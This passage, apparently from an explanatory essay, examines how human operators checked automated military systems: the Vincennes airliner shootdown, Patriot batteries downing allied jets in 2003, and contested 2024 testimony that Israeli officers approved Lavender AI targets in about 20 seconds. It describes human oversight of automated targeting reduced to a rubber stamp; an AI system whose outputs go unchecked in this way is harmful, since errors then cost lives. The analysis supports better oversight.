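
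The inquiry found that the equipment had worked properly, and blamed stress and the crew's misreading of the data. It faulted one officer for not adequately checking what he told the captain, though the defense secretary had an administrative censure withdrawn. The Navy was investigating its own ship, so an outside inquiry might have put more blame on the design of the displays or on the captain's decisions earlier that morning.

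Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. This meant the captain would fire unless he had evidence that the aircraft was harmless, so missing information led to the shot. If he had instead required evidence of hostility, the missing information would have been a reason to wait, although a real F-14 might have attacked the ship while he waited.

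Patriot batteries, ground-based launchers that defend against missiles and aircraft, went wrong in a different way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fox News reported that they apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but also one British and one American fighter, killing three people. Two of the 11 shootdowns, or 18%, therefore hit friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

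A British military inquiry examined the loss of the British Tornado fighter. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile that homes in on radars flying straight at them. The system got no reply to its electronic request for the aircraft to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed the display and fired.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that the military had trained operators to trust its software. SpaceNews reports that the Board thought the batteries had too much autonomy and wanted operators more involved in choosing targets. The Board also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the identification problem was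 "not exactly a surprise" to the Board, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

A greater role for operators would probably have helped only if they also had better information. The officers who dismissed the 1979 attack warning could check NORAD's display against the sensors. A sceptical Patriot crew with one minute, one radar and a missile apparently heading for them could do little except hesitate. Connecting the battery to other radars would have let the crew check what their own radar showed.

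Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but could have made the Patriot crews even less likely to question their displays, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effects. In both cases, the crew needed a quick way to check the claim against other evidence.

Both inquiries began because people had died. Investigators didn't reconstruct the many occasions when crews with equally little time correctly held their fire, so these cases can't show how often a few minutes, or one minute, is enough.

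### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call alleged that officers had approved bombing targets in Gaza with hardly any checking. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) reports that before the war, the military allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

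One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, to make sure it was a man. According to Longreads (2024), which excerpts the investigation, the army didn't require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone, even though it reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's choices were errors. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, described a check of "just a few seconds".

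The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also denied using an AI system to identify militants and described its software as a tool that helps analysts.

The allegation is serious, but it rests on contested testimony. The six officers are anonymous and may not be typical, and outsiders can't check what they did. The military's statement that its rules require verification doesn't show that officers followed them. A 20-second approval may also have followed longer work by other analysts, although the testimony suggests that officers often relied on the system's output directly. Time-stamped records like those of Utah's search warrants would resolve much of the disagreement.

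If the testimony is accurate, the problem was what officers checked as well as how little time they took. Twenty seconds is enough to read about 80 words, which could include the main evidence that someone is a militant. But an officer who checks only whether the target is a man will miss nearly every case in which the system has picked the wrong man, even if given five minutes. The approval then isn't an independent decision about whether the target is a militant, because no evidence on that question could have changed it.

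AI targeting software has spread beyond Israel. The Conversation describes the US military's Project Maven, which has supplied AI targeting used in the Middle East and Ukraine. NATO bought a version of Maven's software in 2025. The US Air Force's DASH experiments, also in 2025, measured how long planning took but not how long the commander's approval took.

Armed forces could measure how well approval works without waiting for a disaster by planting test cases in the exercises they already hold with simulated targets. For example, they could include a hospital that the software has mislabelled as a command post.
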